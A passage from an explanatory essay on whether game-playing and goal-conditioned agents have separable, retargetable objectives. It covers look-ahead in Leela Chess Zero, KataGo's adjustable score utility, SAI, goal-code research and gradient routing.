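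For each puzzle, the researchers made a slightly different board by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They chose changes that made Leela stop choosing the correct move but barely affected the small network. They then patched activations from the changed board into Leela's run on the original, one square and one layer at a time.

In the knight puzzle, the change was on h6. Patching h6 had the largest effect in an early layer, h4 became important in the middle layers, and g6 mattered most in a late layer. The importance of h4 is striking because the rook does not reach that square until two moves later.

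The same pattern held on average across the puzzles. The researchers measured effects in log odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the correct move. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Among squares other than the changed one and the landing squares of the first and third moves, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

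One of the network's 360 attention heads often carries information from the square where the third move lands to the square where the first move lands. Each head has 4,096 attention weights, one for every ordered pair of squares. Setting the single weight that links these two squares to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

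Other heads help with the consequences of a future move. The researchers found 22 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move put a rook on h4, for example, they blocked information flowing out of h4 through the rook heads, except to the square the rook came from, so that the network could still represent the move but not what the rook would attack from there. Such edits reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of puzzles with longer solutions. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

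A probe that compared pairs of squares predicted where the third move would land with 92 per cent accuracy. It reached only 15 per cent on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe was not simply solving the puzzles itself.

Together, these experiments are good evidence that the network uses information about future moves, at least in some positions. Most effects were weaker when the opponent's reply did not land on the same square as the first move. Filtering had raised the share of puzzles where both moves land on the same square from 47 to 83 per cent, so the average effects probably overstate how much look-ahead matters in ordinary play.

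The experiments also show much more about how to disrupt the network's look-ahead than how to direct it. In Filan's interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner said that subtracting the probe's direction often hurt performance, but so did other changes of similar size. The team had not shown that adding a probe's vector could make the network choose a different move, though researchers had done this kind of edit in Sokoban.

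### Longer lines and alternatives

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to longer puzzles. Patching the landing square of the fifth move affected the network's choice in most kinds of five-move puzzle. Probes on the network could also predict the seventh move, the player's fourth, slightly better than probes on a random network. The seventh move seems close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

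How the network looks ahead depends heavily on the position. The head that carries information back from the third move can also carry it back from the fifth, but mainly when the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to. This head matters more in lines that end in checkmate, and another head in the same layer matters more in lines that don't.

Jenner and colleagues had studied only positions with one clearly best line. Cruz found 609 puzzles in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of about one half. Patching the landing square of one line's third move often raised the probability of the other line's first move. This shows that the network follows more than one line, but it is weaker evidence that the network compares them, because the two first moves share almost all the probability and anything that makes one less likely will make the other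 more likely.

An informal test that Jenner described to Filan gives more direct evidence on whether the network compares options. In a few puzzles with two ways to start a winning attack, the team interfered with one of the starting moves, and the network's evaluation stayed high. When they interfered with both, it fell by more than the two separate effects combined. The network seemed to represent that either move was enough to win, but the team never tested this systematically.

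### Calculation or stored patterns

In a post also titled *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner distinguished look-ahead from search, which would involve comparing several lines of play. A commenter doubted that the evidence showed even look-ahead, suggesting that the network might have learned that a knight move to g6 often works when the king is on h8 and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training, it would learn exceptions, such as positions in which a black bishop can drop back to h6 and block the check. The output of such a network would also depend on whether the rook could reach h4, so patching that square would affect it too.

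In unfamiliar positions, a general procedure could combine known moves into an attack the network had never seen, whereas a stored pattern would fail on exceptions that had not appeared in training.

The commenter later tested the network on composed chess problems, which are unlike most positions from real games. Filtering a large collection left 1,895 problems with exactly one winning move, including 1,274 forced mates. The network picked the right first move slightly more than half the time. It solved longer mates more often than shorter ones, although longer mates should be harder for a network that calculates them. Its predicted chance of winning was around 40 per cent for the mates it solved, whatever their length, and around 30 per cent for those it missed. An engine that had found a forced mate would predict an almost certain win.

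The commenter accepted that the network might still look ahead occasionally but concluded that calculation could not account for a substantial part of its strength. Jenner replied that these problems were probably too hard to settle the question. The network might often have picked the right first move because it looked natural, without representing why it won. Jenner's team had excluded puzzles that a weak network could solve to avoid such lucky guesses. But Jenner agreed that look-ahead might account for only a small part of the network's strength, and expected most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns.

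They also disagreed about what counts as a pattern. Jenner saw a continuous range of cases, in which a rule about a rook giving mate on h4 could extend to the whole file, then to any rook mate, and eventually to a rook trapping a queen. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle, partly because the same attention heads work in many positions. Cruz likewise says these methods cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

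Retargeting depends mainly on how much of the network would still be useful under another objective. A head that follows knight moves could help with any objective, but a stored rule that a certain sacrifice leads to mate helps only a player who wants to give mate.

### Finding a move and then rejecting it

Sandmann and colleagues found that the network can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. They passed the activations from each layer through the policy head to see which move the network would have chosen at that point. In many puzzles, a middle or late layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not.

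They selected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated the earlier experiments on them. The network still represented the future moves, and patching those representations still affected the probability of the correct move. In 87.3 per cent of the puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, but the network usually chose a quiet move instead. Later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

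To test whether this caution caused the mistakes, the researchers used formulas from an old version of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, to measure how much each move reduced the opponent's threats. They calculated the change in activations that would make the network favour threat-reducing moves more, and applied the opposite change near the last layer. The network then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same method raised the share solved from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent, although the network now failed some puzzles it had previously solved.

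This edit is perhaps the closest anyone has come to changing what the network favours without damaging its look-ahead. It suggests that some preferences act late enough to be edited separately. But caution serves the goal of winning rather than competing with it, and the edit made the network better at finding wins. On the forgotten puzzles, the search that generates the network's training data gave the correct move an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits. The network's caution on these puzzles therefore poorly matched the play that training rewards.

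*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mistake in a newer Leela network. In one position, the network gave an immediate checkmate a probability of only 28.8 per cent. Removing the signal that detected a pawn in front of White's own king raised the probability to 90.6 per cent, apparently because the network had been giving too much weight to defence.

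They also broke the network's computation into features, units that respond to particular patterns on the board, and found the 100 that most influenced each of the two leading moves in a position. The two sets overlapped by only 7 per cent on average. The network therefore seems to evaluate each move largely separately, with no obvious shared component that checks every line against a goal.

### An objective that never varies

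Every game that trains Leela rewards winning, so, as in Sokoban, training can build that objective into the weights wherever the value of checkmate is useful, including in the look-ahead itself. Cruz's finding that some heads matter more when a line ends in mate suggests that this has happened to some extent.

The network does estimate how close it is to winning, using its value head, and Lin and colleagues found a feature in a late layer that is usually active only when the player to move is very likely to win. Like the numbers in corridor agent C's table, these estimates reveal the objective but don't provide a place to change it. The policy head does not use the value head's output, so the network alone would choose the same moves even if the value head were replaced with one that predicted something else.

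The replacement would affect the full engine, because its tree search uses the value head's predictions. But the policy head would still direct the search toward moves that are good for winning.

In the post, Jenner noted that Leela could search without explicitly representing the objective of winning, and thought it "quite unlikely" that the network contained a search process that someone could retarget. Jenner also told commenters that the results could not show whether the network was trying to win or pursuing something that usually coincides with winning. The patching experiments don't address this, because they change the network's information about the board. Without information about the mate on h4, the network may reject the knight sacrifice even though its objective is the same, much as the mouse walked to a false cheese location while still seeking cheese.

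### Retargeting Stockfish

A conventional engine has separate parts that people can inspect, so it is easier to see what a new goal would require. In a forum debate about retargeting AI systems, one commenter imagined giving Stockfish the goal of maximising the largest number of pawns it ever has. Taken literally, this goal is met before the first move, because each side starts with eight pawns and can never gain one. A less trivial goal would be to have as many pawns as possible after each side has taken 40 turns, or when the game ends if that happens sooner.

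| Part of the engine | What still serves | What someone must rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Move rules | How the pieces move and when the game ends | Only the score for each ending |
| Tree search | Trying moves and replies, and passing scores back | Shortcuts for choosing which moves to try first or skip |
| Evaluation | Perhaps the method of training it | The evaluation itself |
| Endgame tables | The method of working backward from finished positions | Every stored result |

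The engine's evaluation would be badly wrong for the new goal. According to *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), most modern engines use a small neural network to evaluate the positions that their tree search reaches. Stockfish treats being checkmated as the worst possible result, but being checkmated early with all eight pawns on the board would now be a perfect score. Promoting a pawn to a queen, often a decisive advantage, would lose a point. A programmer would need only minutes to replace the evaluation with a pawn count, but the count would not show which pawns the engine was about to lose.

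The tree search would still work, but much more slowly. With 30 legal moves at each turn, searching six moves ahead reaches 30⁶, or 729 million, final positions. Stockfish uses alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines that cannot change the decision. If it always tries the best move first, it examines only about 54,000 of those positions, but with the worst ordering it saves nothing. Shortcuts that put winning moves first would often order moves poorly when the goal is to save pawns.

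The endgame tables record which positions with few pieces are won, drawn or lost, so the engine would need new tables. The commenter concluded that the best algorithms for a given amount of computing power will rarely be easy to retarget, because much of their speed comes from knowledge that serves only one goal. Distance estimates in the route-finding algorithm A*, for example, serve only one destination. Finding equally good shortcuts for keeping pawns would probably require a separate learning process.

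Leela's network has rough counterparts to some of Stockfish's parts. Its piece-movement heads resemble the move rules, the heads that carry information back from future moves do part of what a search does, and the preference for safety in its late layers resembles part of an evaluation. But nobody can replace one of these as a programmer could in Stockfish, because training did not keep them separate.

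### What other objectives have shown so far

An experiment with a different chess network supports this division between general and specialised knowledge. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to copy Stockfish's moves and then had it play Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. Standard Stockfish cannot play Horde because Black's objective is not checkmate, so the researchers used a version built for chess variants as the opponent.

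When the network played Black in Horde, 97 per cent of its moves were legal. However, its Lichess rating was only 1178, compared with 1550 in ordinary chess. In Chess960, which keeps the usual objective but shuffles the starting pieces, it reached 1571, so an unfamiliar starting position alone does not explain the drop. But Horde positions are much stranger than those in Chess960, and nobody had told the network about the new objective or edited it to pursue that objective. It was applying ordinary chess habits, some of which, such as capturing pieces, also help in Horde.

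Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, edited chess networks to change which moves they favour. They used Maia, a family of networks that predict the moves of human players at particular skill levels. They took 40 puzzles for each of three tactics, including the fork, in which one piece attacks two others, and rewarded the network for choosing the correct move. They then calculated how its activations would have to change to make rewarded moves more likely, and averaged these changes into a steering vector for each tactic.

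On new puzzles, each vector alone multiplied the typical probability of the correct move by about 1.5, and all three together multiplied it by about 2.2. Poupart and colleagues caution that these figures measure a preference for certain tactics, not playing strength. Forks also help a player win, so the edits did not give the network a new final goal. In principle, though, an experimenter could use the method with any reward, including one for keeping pawns.

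No published experiment has retargeted Leela or a similar chess network to an objective other than winning. The commenter who tested composed problems suggested fine-tuning Leela on helpmates, in which both sides cooperate to reach checkmate. A network with a general look-ahead procedure should adapt faster than one that relies on patterns for beating an opponent. Jenner expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than a new network would, but mostly by reusing something closer to patterns. Quick learning alone would therefore not settle the dispute.

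A more informative test would freeze the layers that do most of the look-ahead and retrain only the later layers, with keeping pawns as the new goal. If the network could then find plans several moves deep that save pawns, and a network with random frozen layers could not, the look-ahead would have served a goal it was never trained for.

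## Go networks: reading ladders and playing for points

Training builds a chess network's objective into its weights, and nobody has found a way to replace it there. Some Go programs keep part of their objective in settings outside the network, so users can change the goal without changing the weights.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 × 19. At the end, each player scores a point for every intersection they occupy or surround. White also receives a bonus called komi, typically 7.5 points, because Black moves first. A stone's liberties are the empty intersections next to it, and connected stones share their liberties. A player captures a group of stones by filling its last liberty.

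Leela Zero and KataGo are open-source Go programs that play at a superhuman level. Like Leela Chess Zero, each combines a network with a tree search.

### How Leela Zero reads a ladder

A ladder is a forced chase. The attacker leaves a group with one liberty, the defender adds a stone that gives it a second, and the attacker fills one of the two. Repeating this drives the group in a zigzag toward the edge of the board, where it runs out of room and the attacker captures it. But if another of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, lies in the path, the group can connect to it and escape.

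A ladder that crosses the whole board can take about 60 moves to read, according to the forum thread *How LZ reads out ladders* (2020). A network that could judge ladders immediately would save a lot of tree search.

Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, studied how Leela Zero's network reads ladders with the tree search switched off. The network is convolutional, with 47 million parameters and 40 layers of 256 channels each. Du made 50 pairs of boards on which the attacker could continue a ladder, and one board in each pair had a ladder breaker. The network gave the continuing move a typical probability of 39.7 per cent without a breaker and 3.4 per cent with one.

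Du then patched activations from the boards with breakers into runs on the boards without them. The effect of a patch was the share of the gap in log probability that it closed:

effect = (log *p*(patched) − log *p*(no breaker)) / (log *p*(breaker) − log *p*(no breaker)).

Patching only channel 118 in the first five layers had an effect of 79.9 per cent, equivalent to lowering the move's probability from 39.7 to about 5.6 per cent. The patch replaced only 1,805 numbers. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7 per cent.

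The network forms this signal about as early as its architecture allows. Information travels at most two squares per layer in each direction, so in one of Du's examples the breaker could not affect the ladder move before about the fourth layer. By that layer, channel 118 already differed sharply between the two boards.

Nobody has explained how channel 118 computes its signal. It might scan along the diagonal, somewhat as the Sokoban network extends a path. Du identified 154 combinations of layer and channel that seemed to matter, but together they reproduced only about 40 per cent of the channel's effect. Channel 118 handles ladders in only one of the four diagonal directions, though Du's collaborators found similar early channels for the others. The network was much worse at judging ladders when the starting chain was shorter or longer than the two lengths Du used.

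### Reading the board or choosing an aim

Channel 118 seems to encode what is on the board. When Du moved one black stone to remove the ladder, the network's preferred moves changed completely, but the channel's activations looked nearly the same. The channel apparently responds to a stone in a certain diagonal path, whether or not a chase is under way. Other parts of the network must detect the ladder and determine whether it is worth starting.

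The patch therefore gives the network false information about the board, much as a false cheese location did for the mouse. A player trying to lose would need the same information, because knowing which ladders work is as useful for avoiding captures as for making them. As in chess, the objective never varied, so the experiment could not show where the network represents its aim.

Other findings suggest that networks trained on different objectives learn to represent the board in similar ways. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) used probes to predict which Go terms human commentators would use about a position. The probes worked on both a network trained to imitate players and one trained by reinforcement learning. A commenter on Du's post described a smaller network, trained only to predict human moves, that had learned something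 like a map of each player's territory.

This is weak evidence on separability because its only causal experiments concern one tactic in one network. More recent work that traces a network's computation in detail, such as that of Lin and colleagues, has focused on chess. I found no comparable study of a Go network from 2025 or 2026.

### Why programs trained to win give points away

Leela Zero's training rewarded winning by half a point as much as winning by 50. Programs trained this way often make poor moves near the end of a game they are winning, because keeping more points adds little to their chance of winning.

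Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, used a formula that shows why. Their network predicts the current player's lead in points, *a*, and a number *β* for how certain that lead is. The chance of winning with *x* bonus points is then

*p*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(*a* + *x*))).

Suppose a program leads by 10 points and *β* is 1. Its chance of winning is 99.995 per cent, and a move that loses a point lowers it only to 99.988 per cent. A search can hardly detect the difference. If the program instead calculates its chances as though it had 10 fewer points, the same move lowers them from 50 to 27 per cent.

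The Go program SAI, described in a paper of the same name, uses this trick to play for points. Its search works from a deliberately false estimate of who is ahead. In the most extreme setting, the search treats the game as exactly balanced, so every point seems to affect the result.

### KataGo's adjustable utility

KataGo's search counts points directly when it evaluates positions. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) trained KataGo's network to predict the final score and the owner of each intersection as well as the winner. These extra predictions also helped the network learn to play, because they showed which part of the board it had evaluated wrongly. In shorter training runs without them, the network took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength.

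The search combines winning and score into a single number called utility. For a game that ends with a lead of *x* points after komi, the utility is

*U*(*x*) = *w*(*x*) + *c* × (2/π) × arctan((*x* − *x*₀) / *b*),

where *w*(*x*) is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, *b* is the width of the board, and *x*₀ is the lead the network predicted at the start of the search. The score weight *c* determines how much points matter. The arctangent levels off for large leads, which keeps the search from chasing huge but unlikely gains.

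Suppose the network predicts a lead of 3 points on a 19 × 19 board, and the search is comparing two moves. The safe move wins 95 per cent of the time and keeps the predicted lead at 3. The ambitious move wins 85 per cent of the time and raises the predicted lead to 15.

A 95 per cent chance of winning has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, and an 85 per cent chance has a value of 0.70. The safe move gets nothing from the score term because its lead equals *x*₀. The ambitious move gets *c* × (2/π) × arctan(12/19), or about 0.36*c*. (KataGo averages the score term over a range of possible scores, but using the predicted lead alone makes the arithmetic easier to follow.)

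| Score weight *c* | Safe move | Ambitious move | Search prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.70 | Safe |
| 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.84 | Safe |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.06 | Ambitious |

The preference switches when *c* passes about 0.56. Wu used a weight of 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 after that. Users can choose the weights in a settings file. The sample file, *gtp_example.cfg*, lists defaults of 1.0 for winning and 0.10 and 0.30 for two score terms.

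These weights are a goal slot like corridor agent B's, except that programmers, rather than training, put it into the search. Changing the weights doesn't affect the network's ability to read ladders and estimate territory. Changing the goal in the Stockfish thought experiment likewise doesn't affect the tree search, but KataGo is already trained to predict the quantity that the new goal rewards.

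The slot accepts only goals built from things the network predicts. For example, a programmer could reward ownership of the top-left corner, because the network predicts who will own each intersection. But the network learned to make those predictions from games in which both players pursued the original utility. It would predict that a player will give up the corner whenever that helps win the game, even if the new search would never make that trade.

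### Moves the search never tries

The network also proposes which moves to examine, and changing the utility weights does not change its proposals. Like Leela Chess Zero, the network was trained to imitate the results of searches. Those searches maximised the old utility, so the network still favours moves that served it.

A proposal matters because the search can examine only a small fraction of possible games. In the version that Wu describes, each step of the search picks the move *m* with the highest value of

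*V*(*m*) + 1.1 × *P*(*m*) × √*N* / (1 + *n*(*m*)).

Here *V*(*m*) is the average utility the search has found after move *m*, *P*(*m*) is the probability the network gave that move, *N* is the number of trials from the current position, and *n*(*m*) is the number of those that began with *m*. The search assigns an untried move a utility up to 0.2 below the position's average. Once it has tried the likely moves, it therefore tries a new one only when 1.1 × *P*(*m*) × √*N* reaches roughly 0.2.

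This takes about 330 trials at a probability of 1 per cent and about 5 million at 0.008 per cent. KataGo's documentation includes a position in which an older network gave the correct move a probability of 0.008 per cent. That was a mistake under the goal the network was trained for. A move that was excellent for a new goal but useless for the old one might get an equally low probability because training had worked as intended.

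This limit may be less strict because, as a commenter on *Is AlphaGo actually a consequentialist utility maximizer* points out, the best moves to search are not always those that look most likely to win. Some kinds of move usually fail but are occasionally very good. A network trained to guide a search should propose some of these moves, and a few may suit a new goal, although the network still proposes them because they might achieve the old one.

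The network's move proposals, learned for the old goal, are less useful for a new goal the more the two goals differ. Moves that gain points usually help to win, so the search would probably still find most of the useful moves after a change to KataGo's score weight. If the goal were to lose, however, the search would be guided by a network trained to avoid losing moves. More searching would help, as would retraining the network on games played with the new utility. No published experiment appears to have measured how much the old proposals hinder the pursuit of a new goal.

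### Playing for points with a network trained to win

The closest test comes from SAI, whose networks Morandin and colleagues trained on a 9 × 9 board almost entirely to win. They then switched the search to playing for points. The strongest networks, playing White against the weakest of three opponents, raised their average winning margin from 7.5 points to as much as 31.2, and their chance of winning hardly fell. The moves the networks had already learned to propose evidently included enough good ones to allow a large change in behaviour.

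Against equal opponents the gains were smaller, at most 7.6 points for White, and the networks won less often. Morandin and colleagues had expected this loss in strength because a search that underestimates its lead takes unnecessary risks, and one that treats a losing position as balanced overestimates its chances. When they used the new setting only if the program was ahead, most of the loss disappeared. The old proposals may have contributed to the remaining loss, but the experiment did not separate their effect from that of the new goal.

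*Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022) trained a network for points from the beginning, on the same size of board, using 1.4 million games of self-play. The program was weaker than SAI and lost 14 of 15 games to a strong amateur. In balanced positions it often tried for a larger margin when it could have won narrowly, and lost as a result. A network that has learned to win may therefore be a better starting point for a program that plays for points than a network trained on points alone, but this was a single training run, and the comparison with SAI measured wins, not points.

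### Changing what counts as a win

A user can also redirect KataGo by changing komi. The network takes komi and some of the rules as inputs, so this can change the moves it proposes, whereas changing the score weight affects only the search. For example, if a user raises White's komi by 20 points, Black wins only the games it would otherwise have won by more than 20, and the network can propose moves suited to that harder task.

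Wu prepared the network for this by varying komi during training. Most games used a value near 7, but 5 per cent drew from a much wider range. Leela Zero's network was not trained on varied komi, because its inputs indicated only whether the current player was giving or receiving 7.5 points. The commenter on Du's post recalled that when people tried values in between, many of the networks responded fairly sensibly, but some of the later and larger ones behaved nonsensically.

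The rule settings have a similar limit. Some older KataGo networks do not support every rule option, and according to KataGo's *Analysis Engine* documentation, the program warns users who request an unsupported one. An input can reliably redirect a network only if the network was trained to use it.

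## Agents trained with the goal as an input

KataGo's network adapts to an unusual komi because Wu varied komi during its training. Some designers vary the whole goal in the same way, by training a goal-conditioned policy π(*a* | *s*, *g*), which gives the probability of each action *a* in state *s* when the goal is *g*. They often also train a value function *V*(*s*, *g*), which estimates how well the agent will do from *s* if it pursues *g*. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (Sakib, Chowdhury et al., 2026) traces such policies to Kaelbling's 1993 work and says that Schaul and colleagues scaled them up in *Universal Value Function Approximators* (2015). A language model that receives its task in a prompt is goal-conditioned in a looser sense.

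Such a policy can learn about many goals from one recorded walk. If an agent walks along the corridor from cell 1 to cell 5, its path also contains routes from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 4. In total, it contains ten pairs of a starting cell and a later cell. Hindsight relabelling trains the policy on such pairs, whatever goal the agent was pursuing. The same weights handle every pair, so what the network learns about moving toward one goal can help it reach others.

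A goal-conditioned policy therefore has a goal slot by design, like corridor agent B. Agent B uses the same movement rule for every target, but a trained network might not, because every later layer can mix the goal with the rest of the input.

### Swapping only the goal

*NI-ACT* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of slot directly with a simulated robot arm. Three coloured cubes lay on a table, and the goal input, which the researchers derived from recordings of monkeys' brain activity, indicated the direction of the one to lift. Each layout appeared in three training demonstrations, each with a different target cube, so the policy could not work out the target from the camera images and had to learn to use the goal input.

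With the correct input, the arm approached the intended cube in all 30 test scenes and lifted it in 27. The researchers then replaced only the goal input. In 16 scenes, the new input indicated a different cube. The arm followed the new input in 13 of these scenes, lifted nothing in the other three, and never lifted the original target.

In another comparison, how the goal was fed into the network also affected the arm's skill. Li and colleagues trained three policies on the same goals in different formats: a code of 128 numbers, a simple label for one of seven directions, and a direction given by two numbers. All three policies approached the right cube in all 30 scenes, but they completed 27, 21 and 19 lifts respectively. In a larger set of scenes, feeding the same label into a different part of the network lowered completion from 68.6 to 53.9 per cent. The researchers did not repeat the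 training with different random seeds, so chance may explain some of these gaps.

### What a goal code must contain

A goal given as an image or a full description of a scene contains far more information than the policy needs, so designers often compress it into a shorter code. They commonly train this code to predict the value *V*(*s*, *g*). *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) proved that such a code can predict value perfectly and still lack information the policy needs to act.

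To see why, suppose the agent in the corridor loses 1 point for every step, with a discount factor of 0.9. The value of a goal *d* steps away is then −(1 − 0.9^*d*) / (1 − 0.9), which is −1 for one step and −1.9 for two. For an agent in cell 3, cells 2 and 4 are each one step away, so both have a value of −1. A code that records only the distance is enough to predict both values correctly. But the policy receives the same code for both goals, even though one requires a step left and the other a step right.

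Hyeon and colleagues call a code *Z* action-sufficient if

*I*(*A*; *G* | *S*, *Z*) = 0,

where *A* is the best action, *G* the goal and *S* the state. The left-hand side measures how much the full goal would add to someone's knowledge of the best action if they already knew the state and the code. If cells 2 and 4 are equally likely goals in the example, it equals one bit, the answer to a single left-or-right question. The corresponding quantity for value is zero, so the code is value-sufficient but not action-sufficient.

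The researchers tested the theory in a 4 × 4 grid game small enough for exact calculation. The agent's success depended much more on whether the code preserved information about actions than on whether it preserved value. They also tested simulated robot-arm tasks in which a planner passes subgoals to a controller. Training the code together with the controller, instead of with the value function, raised success from 16 to 41 per cent on a three-cube task and from 1 to 28 per cent on a four-cube task.

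Passing the subgoal uncompressed loses no information, but it scored only 23 per cent on the three-cube task. Hyeon and colleagues attribute the low score to irrelevant detail, which makes subgoals harder for the planner to predict. A good code therefore has to suit both the planner that produces it and the controller that uses it.

In *Dual Goal Representations*, Park, Mann and Levine (2025) also describe a goal by its distance, but from every state instead of only the current one. In the corridor, cell 4 becomes the list (3, 2, 1, 0, 1). An agent in cell 3 can compare the entries for its neighbours, which are 2 for cell 2 and 0 for cell 4, and step right. They prove that such a list always contains enough information for an optimal policy and leaves out irrelevant details such as visual noise. A learned approximation improved performance across a set of 20 simulated tasks.

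Writing this code for a new goal requires working out the shortest route from every state, so much of the planning happens in advance. The policy then only has to find the move that lowers the distance. Adding a wall could also change the code even if the goal stayed the same.

Sakib and colleagues tested whether policies use these distances. They calculated exact distance lists for simulated mazes, then added increasing amounts of fixed noise. In a large maze, a four-legged robot trained with one algorithm reached the goal 32.2 per cent of the time with a learned code, 30.0 per cent with the exact code and 31.9 per cent with a code of random numbers for each cell. Across 16 noise settings and two algorithms, average success stayed within 7.6 percentage points of the exact-code result, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

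By contrast, adding the same kind of random code to the agent's own position more than doubled its success. The researchers conclude that these agents were limited by how the network received their current position, not by the quality of the goal code. They found this benefit only in navigation, not in manipulating objects.

The two studies can be reconciled because in both, the policy needed different codes for goals that call for different actions. Random codes contain no information about distance, but they differ from cell to cell, and adding fixed noise generally leaves them different. A code that records only the agent's distance from the goal is the same for equally distant goals in opposite directions.

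The random code also shows that an agent can respond correctly to every goal it was trained on without having a general method for interpreting new ones. The code for each cell is unrelated to the codes for nearby cells, so the policy would have no way to interpret the code for a cell that was never a goal in training.

### Moving the target after the agent has started

A policy may respond well to a new target at the start of a task but poorly later. In *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) found this in a robot model that had learned to grip a roller with two arms. All of the model's training demonstrations used stationary targets. The model finds the target in its camera image, so the experiment changed the target's location but not the kind of object the robot sought.

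The researchers let the robot take up to 48 actions toward one position. They then moved the roller to each point of a grid and had the model plan again from the new image. They measured the gain, which is how far the planned grip moved in the direction of the roller's shift, divided by the size of that shift. A gain of 1 means the plan follows the target fully. They also measured the area enclosed by the planned grip points, called the response area, as a share of its size at the start.

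| Actions already taken | Gain | Response area | Successful grasps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.897 | 100% | 95.77% |
| 8 | 0.806 | 77.82% | 84.13% |
| 16 | 0.636 | 46.24% | 67.20% |
| 32 | 0.225 | 6.12% | 30.16% |
| 48 | 0.078 | 1.47% | 19.58% |

The area falls faster than the gain because it depends on the square of the distances. After 32 actions the gain is about a quarter of its starting value, so the area is about a sixteenth. At that point the planned grip still moved in roughly the right direction, but not nearly far enough.

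The researchers trace the problem to the training data. Every demonstration began from about the same posture, so the data paired that posture with many different targets, but it paired each later posture only with the target the arms were already approaching. The model has no memory of its earlier actions, but the posture indicates where the robot was heading, and late in the task this seems to outweigh the image. The posture therefore acts as an unintended second goal input, which is a failure of completeness. The study did not examine the model's internals, so it does not show where in the network the two signals conflict.

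A workaround supports this explanation. The researchers edited the camera image to show the robot in its starting posture and the target where it would be at the moment of the grasp, then joined the resulting plan to the robot's actual movement. With a moving roller, success rose from 10 to 83.33 per cent without further training. Part of the gain came from predicting the target's motion, but success was 51.67 per cent when the researchers kept the prediction and planned from the robot's current posture. The model could still plan a grasp at the new location, but did so much more reliably from a familiar posture.

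Anyone testing a retargeted agent should therefore change the target partway through a task as well as at the start.

### Knowledge that serves every goal

A theoretical result suggests that agents with many goals share some knowledge across those goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to reach enough multi-step goals must have learned a world model, meaning an estimate of *P*, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

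Their theorem covers environments with finitely many states, all reachable from one another, that the agent observes fully. Suppose that for every goal of up to *n* successive steps, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible. Its policy then determines an estimate *P̂* that satisfies

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

If *P* is 0.5 and *δ* is 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of 101 steps.

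The proof recovers the estimate by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose an action opens a stiff door with unknown probability. An experimenter could let the agent choose between making the door open at most six times in ten attempts and making it open at least seven times. A competent agent picks the more likely option, so the experimenter can narrow down the probability by repeating the choice with different thresholds. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's result that a policy alone cannot rule out any reward function, because here the experimenter already knows the goal.

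Agents whose goals concern only the immediate result of their next action are an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can behave optimally even if its policy contains no information about these probabilities. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the main result to agents that cannot observe their whole environment.

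The theorem is weaker evidence for separability than the paper's title may suggest. A network could store knowledge of how doors work once and use it for every goal, because that knowledge doesn't depend on why someone wants to open them. But Richens and colleagues note that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. A giant version of corridor agent A, with a separate list of instructions for every goal, would meet the theorem's conditions if it performed well enough. An experimenter could work out the world model from its lists, but the agent would have no way to plan for a goal without a list.

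### A module for each goal

Designers can also control where a network learns each behaviour. Ordinary training calculates a gradient, which is used to adjust each weight to improve the result. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) blocks parts of the gradient with a mask that depends on the training example. Only the chosen part of the network then learns from that example, although the whole network still produces the output.

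Researchers trained an agent on a 5 × 5 grid with two kinds of target square, diamonds and ghosts. Its network had a module for each kind and a gate that mixed their outputs. When an episode ended on a square whose type the researchers could observe, they updated only the matching module and trained the gate to select it. Afterwards they could send the agent to diamonds by turning off the ghost module. This worked to some extent even when they could observe the type of just 1 per cent of the target squares during training. At 5 per cent, the method matched others that had six times as much information.

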